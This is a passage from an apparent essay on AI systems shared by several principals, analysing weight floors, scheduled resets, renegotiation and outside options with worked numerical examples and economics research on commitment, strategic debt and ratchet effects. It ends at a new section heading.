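In Robinson and Herbster's version of the floor, each expert's minimum weight follows its past record. After each observation,

new minimum = (1 − θ) × old minimum + θ × a × current weight,

where a is the total of all the minimums and θ sets how quickly old success fades.

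Suppose ten principals share an AI, with a at 0.02 and θ at 0.001. Each starts with a minimum of 0.002. If Bob then holds nearly all the weight for several thousand days, his minimum rises towards 0.02. After another 1,000 days with almost no weight, it is still about 0.007. If he is then right again, at the usual drift of 0.081 nats a day, he recovers about 16 days sooner than he would from 0.002.

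The minimum for Carol, who has never led, falls to about 0.0007 in the first 1,000 days. She would then need about 12 days longer than under an equal minimum.

Robinson and Herbster didn't test the method on data. They compared guarantees for 500,000 experts and 4,000 rounds in which the best expert changes 40 times. If the same five experts keep taking turns, their formula limits the extra log loss to about 545 nats, against about 762 for ordinary fixed share. (For practical evidence that memory helps, they cite earlier work by others, including a study of computer caches.)

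With ten experts, three of which take turns, the same formulas give a worse guarantee with memory (about 472 nats) than without it (about 318), because finding the right expert among ten is easy anyway. Memory gives the better guarantee only when there are more than about 570 experts, so a few companies or states that share an AI would have little reason to use it.

### Testing a floor on the frozen lake

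Statistical models can't refuse to take part or change their forecasts to gain influence, so these experiments don't show what a minimum weight would do for principals or how principals would respond to one. Desai and colleagues' agent on the frozen lake served two principals with different goals, but it followed the Bayesian update without a minimum weight.

A simple experiment could add a minimum weight. The agent had already worked out what to do at every possible weight, so the researchers would only need to raise the losing principal's weight to the minimum before the agent looked up its next action. Lu and Zhang prove that building the minimum into the update gives the same weights as updating first and correcting afterwards, so the experiment would need to test only one version. The agent's plans would still assume ordinary Bayesian weights in the future, but a second run could recompute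 the plans with the minimum included.

The agent should make several hundred trips in a row, carrying its weights from each trip to the next. We can predict some of the results. Suppose one move in five goes wrong, as principal 2 believes, and the floor is 0.1. Principal 1 thinks wrong moves are impossible, so each one sends his weight back to 0.1. Each correct move multiplies the ratio of his weight to principal 2's by 1.25, and ten consecutive correct moves lift his weight above one half. His weight would average about 0.24 and exceed one half on about one move in nine. The agent might then keep turning back towards his goal, so the researchers should count the moves it wastes.

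If the ice stopped being slippery halfway through the series, Principal 1 would need only ten moves without a slip to regain half the weight. With a separate Bayesian record, his weight would stay at 0.1 permanently, because the record fell to zero at the first slip.

A fair comparison between a weight floor and fixed share should match the average weight each rule gives the losing principal, because rules with the same guaranteed minimum can protect him to very different degrees. On ice without slips, a floor of 0.1 leaves principal 2 with a weight of exactly 0.1. A sharing rate of 0.2 guarantees him the same minimum, but his weight settles at about 0.32.

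The original lake also leaves no room for compromise, because its two goals are in different places. A third goal could provide a compromise if it were worth 0.8 to each principal, who values his own goal at 1 and the other's at 0. If all three were equally easy to reach, the agent would choose the shared goal whenever neither principal had more than 0.8 of the weight. A floor of 0.21 would therefore always send the agent to the shared goal, while a floor of 0.19 would still let one principal gain enough weight to send it to his own.

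For each rule, the researchers should report the average reward, the reward of the worse-served principal, and the reward each principal expected at the start, given his own beliefs. The expected rewards show how much the floor reduces ex ante Pareto efficiency. With 1,000 independent series, estimates of how often the agent ends at a given goal would typically be off by less than two percentage points due to chance.

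Simulated principals can't consent, so a later version would need human participants. Pairs of participants could receive different evidence about the ice, see the update rule, and choose between sharing the agent and taking a fixed payment. The researchers would pay those who shared according to the goals the agent reached. If participants could leave halfway, the experiment would show whether a floor keeps the losing side from leaving.

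## Can weights be reset or renegotiated after one side has lost?

Floors, fixed share and discounting all adjust the weights after every observation. The principals could instead let the ordinary Bayesian update run and restore lost influence from time to time, either through resets scheduled in advance or by renegotiating once they see who has lost. Renegotiation needs the winner's agreement, which the winner seldom has a reason to give, whereas a scheduled reset takes effect without further consent.

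### Resets on a schedule

In the running example, Alice forecasts 0.6 every day, Bob forecasts 0.4, and Alice is right. If the AI resets both weights to one half after every 20 observations, Bob's weight typically falls to about 0.165 just before each reset.

This doesn't guarantee him any weight within a block. Twenty "yes" observations in a row would cut his weight to 0.0003, and if something he had called impossible happened, he would have no weight until the next reset.

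Each block is a new Bayesian run from equal weights, so the pooled forecast's loss can exceed that of the block's better principal by at most ln 2 (0.69 nats), or 0.035 nats per observation over 20 observations. When Alice is right, the excess loss averages less, about 0.015 nats per observation, and Bob's weight averages about 0.36. Fixed share at a rate of 0.1 gives Bob nearly the same average weight with slightly less excess loss and no sudden jumps. Resets are easier to check, though, because anyone can tell from the date whether one is due.

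Resets also help when the world changes. If the true frequency switches to 0.4, Bob's weight returns to one half within 20 days, no matter how long Alice was right before the switch.

### Why resets make bets smaller

Under Critch and Russell's theorem, a principal who wins a bet carries the extra weight into every later decision, including decisions unrelated to the bet. Resetting the weights after each block of decisions confines a bet's effect to the block in which it was made.

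Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of today's cake in the usual way, but agree that tomorrow's will be white. The AI can divide both cakes finely, and each principal's utility is the logarithm of his or her share. Without a reset, whoever is right about today's cake gets 0.9 of both. If the AI resets the weights overnight, it splits the second cake equally. Each principal then expects a log share of −0.693 from that cake instead of −0.325, which is as bad as losing 31% of one's share. Raising the stakes on the first cake wouldn't make up for this, because the 90/10 division of that cake already suits them both.

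The table extends the calculation to a case with a new, finely divided cake every day. The last column shows how much each principal expects, by their own beliefs, to lose in the long run compared with a Bayesian update that never resets. The figures are approximate.

| Observations between resets | Bob's weight just before a typical reset | Limit on the pool's extra log loss, per observation | Expected loss, as a fraction of one's share |
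|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.165 | 0.035 | 41% |
| 50 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 21% |
| 365 | Almost 0 | 0.002 | 7% |

If the weights always stayed equal, the loss would be 50%, so resetting every 20 days gives up most of the benefit of the bets. A yearly reset gives up little of it, but Bob typically spends ten months of each year with a weight below 0.02. As with fixed share, a designer can avoid some of this tradeoff by resetting only the weights used for forecasting.

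### Why the winner has no reason to give weight back

After a red cake, Alice has a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. A policy that follows the theorem is still efficient by their current beliefs, so any change that helped Bob would hurt Alice. She would refuse it.

Bob can change her mind only with something from outside the contract. He might offer evidence she lacks, or money the AI doesn't control, in exchange for weight. He might also be able to leave, or to obstruct the AI by withholding something it needs, such as a password or a permit.

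Critch and Russell compare the shared AI to a friend who arbitrates a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. If the friend already holds both stakes, the loser can do little to avoid paying. But an AI that still depends on Bob's data centre is like a friend who hasn't collected Bob's stake, since Bob could withdraw the data centre after losing. Critch and Russell admit that the contract's appeal depends on the principals' willingness to uphold it afterwards.

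### Contracts that nobody wants to leave

Economists have studied this problem in settings where no court will enforce an agreement. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) considers two farming households whose incomes vary from season to season. Whoever has had a good harvest is supposed to help the other. A household that refuses loses all future help and may also face a penalty, such as being brought before the village council. It therefore keeps its promise only if the help it can expect later and the penalty it avoids together outweigh what it has to hand over now.

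Ligon and colleagues work out the best arrangement that both households would always keep to. They track the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, which corresponds to the ratio between two principals' weights. For each possible pair of harvests, both households would stay if the ratio falls within a certain range. If last season's ratio is in that range, it doesn't change. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest end of the range, where one household is indifferent between staying and leaving.

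Adapted to a shared AI, the procedure has five steps:

1. The AI updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. It works out what each principal expects from staying at those weights, by his own beliefs, and compares this with his outside option, meaning what he could secure by leaving.
3. If nobody would do better by leaving, the weights stand.
4. If somebody would, the AI raises his weight until he is just willing to stay.
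5. The next update starts from the new weights.

The last step reduces what Alice has to give up to keep Bob. People value an extra slice less the more cake they have, so she loses less by letting him have slightly more of many cakes than by letting him have most of one.

Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, give a general method for such problems. Ordinary step-by-step optimisation fails, because an AI that looked only at the future would have no reason to honour a promise it made last year to keep somebody from leaving. Marcet and Marimon add a running record of past commitments, which then serves as the weights in the objective for the rest of the contract. Each time a principal has to be persuaded to stay, the record rises by the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint, a number that measures how much the constraint costs. If the principals also disagree about facts, the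 rule becomes

new priority = old priority × probability he gave to the observation + whatever was needed to keep him,

rescaled so that the priorities sum to one.

A weight can't always record a promise precisely. If the robot can only halve the cake or give it away whole, and has to promise Bob 5 units to keep him, a weight of 1/3 leaves it indifferent between halving a red cake and giving it all to Alice. It therefore also has to remember the 5 units to know how often to do each. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) examines Marcet and Marimon's method in cases like this, where the set of possible bargains has flat edges.

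### Do people reset in practice?

Ligon and colleagues also consider a simpler arrangement, from earlier work by Coate and Ravallion, in which the ratio returns to its starting value whenever both households would accept it. This is close to a reset after every harvest. The arrangement allows much less insurance, because a household in trouble can't offer a larger share of later harvests in return for help today.

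They compared both versions with data on consumption in three Indian villages. The version with memory did better than the simpler one in every test they ran, and it explained how households' consumption responded to changes in income. It was less accurate about the differences between households, since richer families consumed less than it predicted. The study suggests that people without enforceable contracts can let past concessions carry over without repeatedly starting afresh. The households in the model agree about probabilities, so we can't infer from the study how people would treat a neighbour who had lost a long series of bets.

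### How an outside option sets a floor

Suppose the AI divides a new cake every day and can split it in any proportion. Alice and Bob have stopped disagreeing, and their utility is logarithmic, so each person's share equals their weight. If Bob left, he could bake the equivalent of 0.15 of the shared cake each day, so he will stay only if his weight is at least 0.15. If a lost bet has cut it to 0.1, the AI raises it to 0.15 and lowers Alice's from 0.9 to 0.85. Bob's outside option works exactly like a floor of 0.15 on his weight, with the new weights carried forward.

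Anything that makes leaving harder lowers the floor. If Bob needed 50 days to build his own oven, had only 0.01 of a cake a day until then, and discounted the future by 1% a day, he would stay for a weight as low as about 0.05. Letting him return later would raise the floor, because he would lose less by leaving.

His confidence also matters. If he still forecasts 0.4 every day and Alice 0.6, he expects to win back his weight by staying. With the same outside option of 0.15, the same discounting and no delay, he would let his weight fall to roughly 0.004 before leaving. The threat of leaving therefore protects a principal least when he is wrong and confident.

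Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, combine the two problems directly. Their traders hold different beliefs, and each can walk away at any time and live on his own income. For two traders, Bob's weight after each observation is

- his minimum, if Bayes' rule would put him below it
- one minus Alice's minimum, if Bayes' rule would put him above that
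- the Bayesian weight otherwise.

The minimum is the lowest weight at which a principal would stay, so it depends on the state of the economy and on what that principal believes.

Both traders then survive, however wrong one of them is, and the market selection hypothesis fails. Cao's traders survived for a related reason, since nobody could seize their wages. Beker and Espino also prove that when two traders never revise their beliefs, and those beliefs differ in a suitable way, the weights settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they started. A principal who bargained for a high starting weight would therefore lose that advantage over time.

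The effect of patience depends on whether people share beliefs. In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1996) finds that if people all have the same information and are patient enough, efficient arrangements share risk fully in the long run. An earlier draft, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1993), describes the lack of commitment as irrelevant in the long run whenever there is a fully efficient allocation that everyone would keep to. When disagreement persists, patience generally no longer makes full efficiency possible. The fully efficient policy would let Bob's weight fall towards zero, and he would leave before it got there. Beker and Espino report that for a large class of differing beliefs, no policy that two traders would always keep to is fully Pareto optimal.

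If the principals can't be bound to a contract forever, the best policy available to them includes a floor at Bob's outside option. That floor is a loss only in comparison with the permanent contract they can't have. Only a floor above the outside option needs a further justification, such as fairness to citizens who never agreed to the bet.

Beker and Espino's test of the model on American share prices is less informative. They tried four versions, and only the one with both differing beliefs and a right to leave matched the observed pattern, in which returns tend to continue over a few quarters and reverse later. But they chose the pessimistic trader's beliefs to fit the short-run continuation, so only the match with the later reversal tests the model.

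### Principals with nowhere to go

An outside option protects only those who have one. In *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, Caro Burnett and Carrasco study two partners who must repeatedly choose a joint action and can't pay each other. Each period, each partner privately learns which action he prefers. To stop them exaggerating, the best arrangement gives a partner who reports a strong preference more say now and less later.

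If neither partner can leave, one of them eventually makes every decision, a result the paper takes from earlier work by Carrasco and Fuchs. If both can leave, and each would rather leave than let the other decide everything, control keeps changing hands and the initial balance of power eventually stops mattering. If only one can leave, that partner ends up deciding everything.

Here the partners lose influence by using it up, whereas Bob loses his by forecasting badly. Still, the last case is a warning for an AI shared between a large state that could build its own system and a small one that couldn't.

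The right to leave also reduces efficiency. Carrasco and Fuchs showed that partners who have to stay can come arbitrarily close to full efficiency if they are patient enough. Caro Burnett and Carrasco prove that when partners have outside options, a gap remains however patient they are, because nobody can pledge away so much future influence that he would rather leave.

An outside option may not last. In Beker and Espino's economy, a trader can always fall back on its own income. But a company that relied on a shared AI for ten years might have dismissed the engineers who could build a replacement, and its floor would have fallen without anyone changing the contract. To preserve the option's value, principals could require that each of them keep a working copy of the system and the data needed to run it.

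With more than two principals, several can leave together. Suppose Bob and Carol could each secure 0.05 of the cake alone but 0.3 as a pair. Individual floors of 0.05 wouldn't keep them, because the contract has to offer the pair at least 0.3. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold points out that earlier models let the whole group coordinate but not its subgroups, and characterises the best contract that no subgroup would abandon. Under that contract, what a member tempted to leave receives depends partly on the incomes of the others who are also tempted.

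### When everybody expects a renegotiation

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which can only halve the cake, needs Bob's password before it can serve anyone. After a red cake, Bob is due nothing, so he loses nothing by refusing to give the password. Alice would rather have half a cake than none, so she agrees to split it.

Both of them can foresee this when they sign. Let q be the chance that the loser manages to force a split. The winner then expects 30 − 10q units and the loser 20q, so each principal expects, by his or her own beliefs,

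0.9 × (30 − 10q) + 0.1 × 20q = 27 − 7q.

If a split is certain, each principal expects 20, the same as without the bet. If each could get 23 alone, they will share the robot only when q is at most 4/7. So the principals may never make the deal, because the loser could reopen it, even though each expects to win.

Bob would gain by giving up this power before the cake appears. He could hand over the password, or leave something valuable with a third party who will return it only if he cooperates. A state with an army and a power grid may find it hard to make such a promise believable.

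A minimum based on outside options causes less damage than open-ended bargaining, since the principals know at the start how much the loser can recover and can take that into account when they decide whether to share the AI.

### Renegotiation-proof contracts

A contract is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never all prefer to replace the rest of it with another contract that they would also keep. The usual threat against breaking an agreement, that all cooperation will end, appears not to be renegotiation-proof. Once Bob has broken his promise, ending cooperation would hurt Alice too, so both would rather keep cooperating. If Bob expects this, the threat doesn't deter him.

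Ligon and colleagues describe a way around the problem when the only penalty for a breach is the end of cooperation. After a breach, the contract continues efficiently on the terms that give the offender the least he would still accept. The other party then gets the most she can, so she won't agree to easier terms for him. In a shared AI, if Bob withheld his data for a week, the system would keep running and his weight would drop to the minimum that keeps him in. Ligon and colleagues' argument is about households with common beliefs, and they only outline it, citing fuller proofs for similar models.

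The plain Bayesian policy also passes the test as long as nobody can leave, because it is efficient after every observation. Scheduled resets fail the test because Alice and Bob both expect to win at the start of each block, so they would both vote to abolish all future resets.

Bob might vote to abolish the resets even on the day before one, when his weight is 0.165. He believes he will overtake Alice anyway, and in the example with a daily cake he expects to lose about 65 nats in total while he catches up. With resets, he expects to lose about 0.52 nats a day for as long as the AI runs. He therefore prefers abolition if the AI will run for more than about four months and he doesn't discount the future. Alice, whose beliefs are correct, agrees at once, and Bob's weight then collapses permanently.

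### Triggers and consent

The principals have to decide in advance what can reopen the weights and whose agreement that takes.

| Trigger | What happens | Who must consent at the time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The AI restores the agreed weights | Nobody | It comes whether or not anyone needs protection |
| A weight below a threshold | The AI restores the agreed weights | Nobody | It can rescue a principal just after his worst error |
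| New evidence | The AI restores the forecasting weights, or the principals begin talks | An assessor they chose at the start | They may dispute what counts as evidence |
| A supermajority vote | The weights change as the vote directs | The required majority | The losers can take back the winner's gains, or the winner can block everything |
| A notice to leave | The AI raises the weight of the principal who gave notice | Nobody, if the outside option can be verified | He may exaggerate his alternatives |

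**Thresholds.** The AI could reset both weights to one half as soon as either falls below 0.05. In the running example, this happens when one side leads by eight observations, which takes about 37 days on average. Unlike a reset by date, this rule guarantees Bob a weight of at least 0.055 before every observation. But if a principal drops from one half to zero because he gave zero probability to something that then happened, the rule immediately returns him to one half, so his worst mistake has no lasting effect on his weight. The threshold could instead trigger a negotiation, but the winner would have to consent and would probably refuse.

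**New evidence.** A trigger based on new evidence suits cases where the world has changed. The principals might agree that the AI will restore Bob's forecasting weight if the observations since a fixed date favour him by 100 to 1. If Alice is still right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. If the true frequency switched to 0.4 on that date, the reset happens after about 60 days. The principals must fix the date beforehand, because anyone who could choose it later would eventually find a lucky run. Other evidence, such as a report that a sensor was faulty or that one principal concealed what he knew, needs judgement. The principals should therefore name an assessor before either knows who will need one.

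**Supermajorities.** With two principals, any supermajority means unanimity, so Alice can veto every change. With ten, the result depends on how votes are counted. Suppose one principal has won 0.7 of the weight and a change needs three quarters of the votes. If each principal has one vote, the other nine can take back everything he won. Everyone would know this at the start, so the bets would be worth little. If votes are proportional to weight, he can block any change. Requiring both kinds of majority also gives him a veto and adds nothing for the losers.

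In Beker and Espino's model, traders know one another's outside options, but a company giving notice to leave a shared AI could easily overstate how well it would do on its own. The AI might raise the company's weight only after an independent estimate of that option, or only if the company has kept a working system that others can inspect.

Repealing a protection needs its own consent rule. Unanimous agreement is usually a good reason to change a contract, but overconfident principals would all agree to abolish the resets that one of them will later need. If the resets are meant to protect Bob from his own forecasts, or citizens from their government's, repeal should also require the consent of someone with no stake in the bets, such as a court, or of the people the losing side represents.

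## How would principals act when they know a reset is coming?

A scheduled reset changes how principals behave before it changes any weights. The leading principal wants important decisions made before she loses influence, while the trailing principal wants them delayed until he has gained some. We can predict what each will do by starting with the last decision and working backwards, because what each wants now depends on what they expect to happen later.

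### Building a year too soon

Suppose Alice has a weight of 0.9 and Bob has 0.1, and next year the AI will reset both to one half. The AI has one plot of land and can build on it only once. It has three choices:

- It can build a factory this year, which is worth 100 units to Alice if the ground stays dry and nothing if it floods. Alice and Bob both put the chance of flooding at 20%, so on average the factory is worth 80 to her. Bob gets nothing from it.
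- It can build the factory next year, when a survey will have shown where the ground is safe. The factory is then certain to be worth 100 to Alice.
- It can build a market hall next year, which is worth 70 to each of them.

Next year, at equal weights, the factory scores 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the hall scores 70, so the AI would build the hall. Under this year's weights, waiting for the hall scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 70 = 70. Building the factory now scores 0.9 × 80 = 72, so the AI does that instead.

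Without a reset, the AI would have waited for the survey and built a safe factory. Alice therefore loses 20 units from the reset, and Bob gains nothing. If building this year had been impossible, each would have got 70.

The AI hurries only if Alice's weight is above 7/8. If her weight is between 0.7 and 7/8, the AI waits and builds the hall, whereas without a reset it would have built the factory. In this example, the reset protects Bob when Alice has a moderate lead, but not when her lead is large and he needs it most.

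The AI hurries because of its own objective, so Alice doesn't have to do anything. An AI that planned as if its weights would never change would wait for the factory and then build the hall after the reset. But Alice also knows the date, and she could tell the AI that the survey will be late.

### Delay and silence on the losing side

Bob would like to delay everything until the reset. If he could delay the building permit by a year, he would keep the AI from acting too soon. He would get 70 units instead of nothing, and the total would rise from 80 to 140.

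In other cases delay is pure waste. Suppose Bob knows of some unused computer chips that the AI could divide between them in proportion to their weights. He gets a tenth of the chips if he reports them now and half if he waits until after the reset. He does better by waiting unless the chips lose more than four fifths of their value before then.

### Investing in bargaining strength

If the contract fixes the new weights, neither principal can improve them by looking strong. If the principals negotiate the weights on the reset date, both have a reason to prepare.

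Suppose Alice and Bob will divide an output of 1 by giving each what he or she could get alone, plus half of what is left. Alice could get 0.2 alone and Bob 0.1, so Alice receives 0.55 and Bob 0.45. If Bob spends 0.05 on a backup system that raises what he could get alone to 0.3, his share rises to 0.55, a net gain of 0.05. But if Alice also spends 0.05 to raise what she could get alone by 0.2, the shares return to 0.55 and 0.45, and each is 0.05 worse off than if neither had invested.

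Some of this spending is useful insurance, since a principal with a working copy of the AI can still leave. Spending meant only to shift the division is wasted.

Resets also discourage investment in what the principals share. Suppose Alice could pay 30 units this year for cooling equipment that would add 50 units to next year's output. If the AI divides output by weight, she would get 45 of the 50 at her current weight but only 25 after the reset, so she doesn't buy it. This is a version of the hold-up problem in economics, in which people invest too little because others can later claim part of the return. The contract could repay Alice's costs before dividing the output, but then someone would have to check what she spent.

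### Tying a successor's hands

Governments that expect to lose an election are in a similar position to Alice's, and economists have two main models of how such governments use public debt.

In Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini's 1990 model, parties disagree about what to spend money on. A government that cares about defence and expects a successor that cares about welfare will borrow heavily and spend the money on defence, because most of the repayment will come out of welfare spending. Either party borrows more when it expects to lose.

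Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider parties that disagree about how much to spend in total. A conservative government that expects to lose can leave debts that force its successor to spend less. If it cares enough about low spending, it borrows more than it would if it were staying in power. A left-wing government does the opposite, leaving a surplus that encourages its successor to spend.

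Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested both models on 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994, which all held elections on the same dates every three years. He estimated how likely each government thought it was to lose from how often power changed hands in its municipality. Right-wing governments certain of defeat had about 15% more debt than those certain of staying in power, while left-wing governments certain of defeat had about 11% less. Persson and Svensson predict this pattern.

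The size of the effect depends on the method. When Pettersson Lidbom used the actual election results instead of his estimates, the effect for right-wing governments was about a third as large. He attributes the difference to measurement error, since a government that lost may not have expected to. His preferred figures also assume that municipalities where power often changes hands don't have other lasting features that affect their debt.

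Both models apply to a shared AI that can commit future resources. Suppose the AI can borrow computing time from next year. At her current weight, Alice gets 90 of every 100 hours it borrows, but after the reset she bears only half the repayment, so she gains at any interest rate below 80%. If Alice wants the AI to use less energy overall and Bob wants it to use more, she might sign contracts that leave it short of power after the reset. If Bob were in the lead, he might build up reserves for the AI to use later, which a designer who watches only for borrowing would miss.

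The comparison isn't exact, because a defeated government usually loses office entirely, while Alice keeps half the weight and so bears more of the damage. But she also knows exactly when her influence will fall.

In a review of the political causes of rising government debt, Yared notes that countries have responded with rules that limit deficits, spending or revenue. The principals could similarly cap how much of next year's computing time the AI may commit in advance. A cap would not have stopped the AI from building the factory, though, because it used resources it already had.

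### When good performance leads to worse terms

Resets can also make principals hide how much they can contribute. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman modelled it in 1980 for managers whose targets rise when they produce more.

For example, suppose Bob supplies computing time to the AI and earns one unit of credit for every hour above his quota. At the reset, his quota rises by 80% of any extra hours he supplied this year. An extra hour earns him 1 unit this year but loses him 0.8 next year. If those are the only two years that matter, his net reward is 0.2 units per extra hour, so he will keep most of his spare capacity to himself.

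Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a related problem in the 1980s, in which a regulator learns a firm's costs from its performance and can't promise to ignore what it learns. An efficient firm then has a reason to look inefficient, since the regulator would pay it less if its efficiency were known. Similarly, a principal whose projects need few resources might exaggerate their needs if the shared AI will use this year's figures to set next year's allotments.

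The ratchet effect depends on how the reset sets the new weights. If they are always one half, nothing Bob reveals can make them worse for him. Weights that respond to need or ability seem fairer, but they give the principals more reason to hide their needs and abilities.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

So far, resets look harmful because they make the principals act too early or too late. But leaving every decision in place until the principals agree to change it can also cause problems.

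Suppose a drought makes water rationing worth 5 units each to Alice and Bob. Once it rains, continued rationing would leave Bob 8 units worse off and Alice 3 units better off. If lifting the ration needs both their votes, Alice will veto it. Bob foresees this and refuses to ration, because he would end up with 5 − 8 = −3. Neither gets the 5 units that rationing would have given them during the drought. If the ration expired automatically, they would both vote for it.

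*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) analyses a general version of this problem. Two players repeatedly choose between two options, and their preferences change over time. The current option stays unless both vote to replace it. Each player's vote therefore depends on both the option he wants now and the default he wants in the next period.

This disagreement reinforces itself. If Alice and Bob expect to disagree more often, the default matters more, so each gives up more today to secure a good one, which makes them disagree even more often. In one numerical example, two very patient players never change anything, though their actual preferences agree 64% of the time. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) conclude that complete gridlock can occur even between players whose preferences are almost the same.

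They also find that players compromise least when circumstances are temporary, because the new default will outlast the circumstances that made the change attractive. Returning to a fixed default raises total welfare under fairly mild conditions, though they construct an exception.

This supports making decisions expire, but resetting the weights leaves past decisions in place. If the AI adopts a rule that only a joint vote can change, the rule survives the reset. Principals who want the benefit that Dziuda and Loeper describe would have to give such rules an expiry date as well. An expiry date can't reverse decisions with lasting physical results, such as building a factory.

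### Budgets that expire

Government agencies often lose unspent money at the end of the financial year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied purchases by the US federal government. They found that spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and made up almost 9% of the annual total.

A careful agency might hold money back for emergencies and spend what remains once the danger has passed, so a peak in spending doesn't prove waste. Stronger evidence of waste is that information technology projects bought at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. Liebman and Mahoney also analyse the gains from letting agencies carry unused money into the next year.

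The agencies are most like a principal who receives a yearly allotment of computing time and can't save it. We should expect such principals to run poor projects in the last days of the year. Letting them carry over some unused time, up to a limit, would reduce the year-end rush without letting anyone build up a large stock.

The evidence applies less directly to Alice's weight. An agency decides how to spend its budget, while Alice can only influence an AI that also counts Bob's interests. Bob also gains whatever priority Alice loses, whereas an agency's unspent money doesn't go to its rival. This may give Alice a stronger reason to hurry than an agency has.

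### Taking risks after a bad first half

A principal who is losing just before a reset may also gamble, because the reset will erase any further loss. The best-known evidence comes from investment funds. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Stoughton, 2024) explains that new money tends to go to the funds with the best results in a calendar year. A manager who is behind in July has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further behind.

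In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) compared how much the returns of 334 growth funds fluctuated before and after the middle of each year from 1976 to 1991. They found that funds doing badly at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than funds doing well. According to a summary in strategy+business, the effect was much stronger in the last few years of the data.

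Later work makes the result less certain. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, point out that low stock returns are usually followed by higher volatility, so a losing fund can become riskier without its manager doing anything. They use the funds' holdings to separate this effect from the manager's own changes. A model by Basak predicts instead that when funds can't bet on falling prices, the mid-year winners choose the more volatile portfolios.

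A principal can gamble by exaggerating his forecasts. Suppose Bob has a weight of 0.2 on the last day before a reset. After one more yes-or-no observation, the robot will either split a cake equally between Alice and Bob or give one of them the whole cake. Bob believes the chance of "yes" is 0.4, and Alice believes it is 0.6. If Bob reports his belief honestly, a "no" raises his weight to 0.27, short of the third he needs to get half the cake. If he claims the chance of "yes" is only 0.1, a "no" raises his weight to 0.36 and he gets half. A "yes" cuts his weight to 0.04, but the reset will set it to one half the next day.

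By his own beliefs, the exaggeration gives him a 60% chance of half a cake instead of no chance. Exaggerating helps him because the robot can't divide the cake finely. If it could, and his utility were logarithmic, exaggerating would lower his expected utility by about 0.34 nats. The fund evidence also comes from a contest with a special prize for those at the top, so it is more relevant to an AI that makes a few large decisions than to one that divides resources in small amounts.

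### Making the date matter less

The table shows several countermeasures applied to the plot of land. In each case Alice starts with a weight of 0.9, and no new evidence changes the weights. The last two columns give average units of utility.

| Rule | What the AI does | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | Waits and builds the factory | 100 | 0 |
| Full reset next year | Builds the factory now | 80 | 0 |
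| Even chance of a full reset next year | Waits, then builds the factory or the hall | 85 | 35 |
| Fixed share, 20% of all weight each year | Waits and builds the factory | 100 | 0 |
| Partial reset to 0.75 and 0.25 | Waits and builds the factory | 100 | 0 |
| Partial reset to 0.65 and 0.35 | Builds the factory now | 80 | 0 |
| Full reset next year, Bob must consent to building now | Waits and builds the hall | 70 | 70 |

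**Random dates.** If a reset next year is only a possibility, the AI might still get to build the safe factory by waiting, so it hurries only if the chance of a reset is above 90%. But Bob can't rely on the reset. If the chance is one in five each year, he has about an 11% chance of going ten years without one. The AI also has a slight reason to hurry every year, instead of a strong reason in the last year before a scheduled reset. With a one-in-five chance of a reset, it would build the factory now if that were worth more than about 96 units, rather than wait for 100 units. The principals also need a source of randomness that none of them can influence or predict.

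Under fixed share, Alice's weight falls only to 0.82 after a year, so the AI can safely wait for the survey. Because the weight shifts gradually, there is no single day on which to concentrate a rush or a gamble. But Bob gets nothing from the land either. Alice's weight takes four years to fall below 0.7, where the hall becomes the better choice. If the survey took that long, the AI would build the factory now. Gradual sharing therefore protects only projects that need a short wait.

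**Partial resets.** In this example, a partial reset doesn't produce a compromise. If Alice keeps a weight above 0.7, the AI builds the factory next year and Bob gets nothing. If she keeps less, the AI would build the hall next year, so it hurries just as it would before a full reset. Partial resets work better when the AI can divide goods finely. Suppose Alice can decide whether the AI divides a stock of goods now or after the reset. Before a full reset, she would wait only if the stock were going to grow by more than 80%. Before a reset to 0.7 and 0.3, she would wait if it were going to grow by more than 29%.

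**Consent for irreversible actions.** The principals could require everyone's agreement to any irreversible action in the last year before a reset. Bob would then refuse the early factory, and the AI would build the hall, which gives the highest total in the table. This is the only rule in the table that reliably gets Bob something.

But a veto also lets Bob demand something in return for his consent. If a storm will ruin the land unless the AI builds this year, he could demand most of Alice's 80 units. Requiring more votes also makes agreement harder to reach. Dziuda and Loeper find that when decisions persist, it makes the decisive voters care more about the default too, and so less willing to compromise. In some of their two-player examples, each player would rather let the other decide alone than keep the mutual veto.

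The principals could replace the veto with a test. In the last year, the AI may take an irreversible action only if it would also choose that action at the post-reset weights. At equal weights, building the factory now scores 40 and waiting for the hall scores 70, so the AI waits. If a storm is coming, building scores 40 and waiting scores 0, so the AI builds without asking Bob.

Both the veto and the test can shift the rush earlier. Two years before the reset, the AI would foresee that the restriction would stop it from building the factory the next year, so it would build at once. A longer restricted period prevents more of this rushing but delays more projects. If the test applied all the time, the AI would have no reason to rush, but the weight Alice had won could never tip an irreversible decision in her favour.

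## Does guaranteed influence make principals careless about accuracy?

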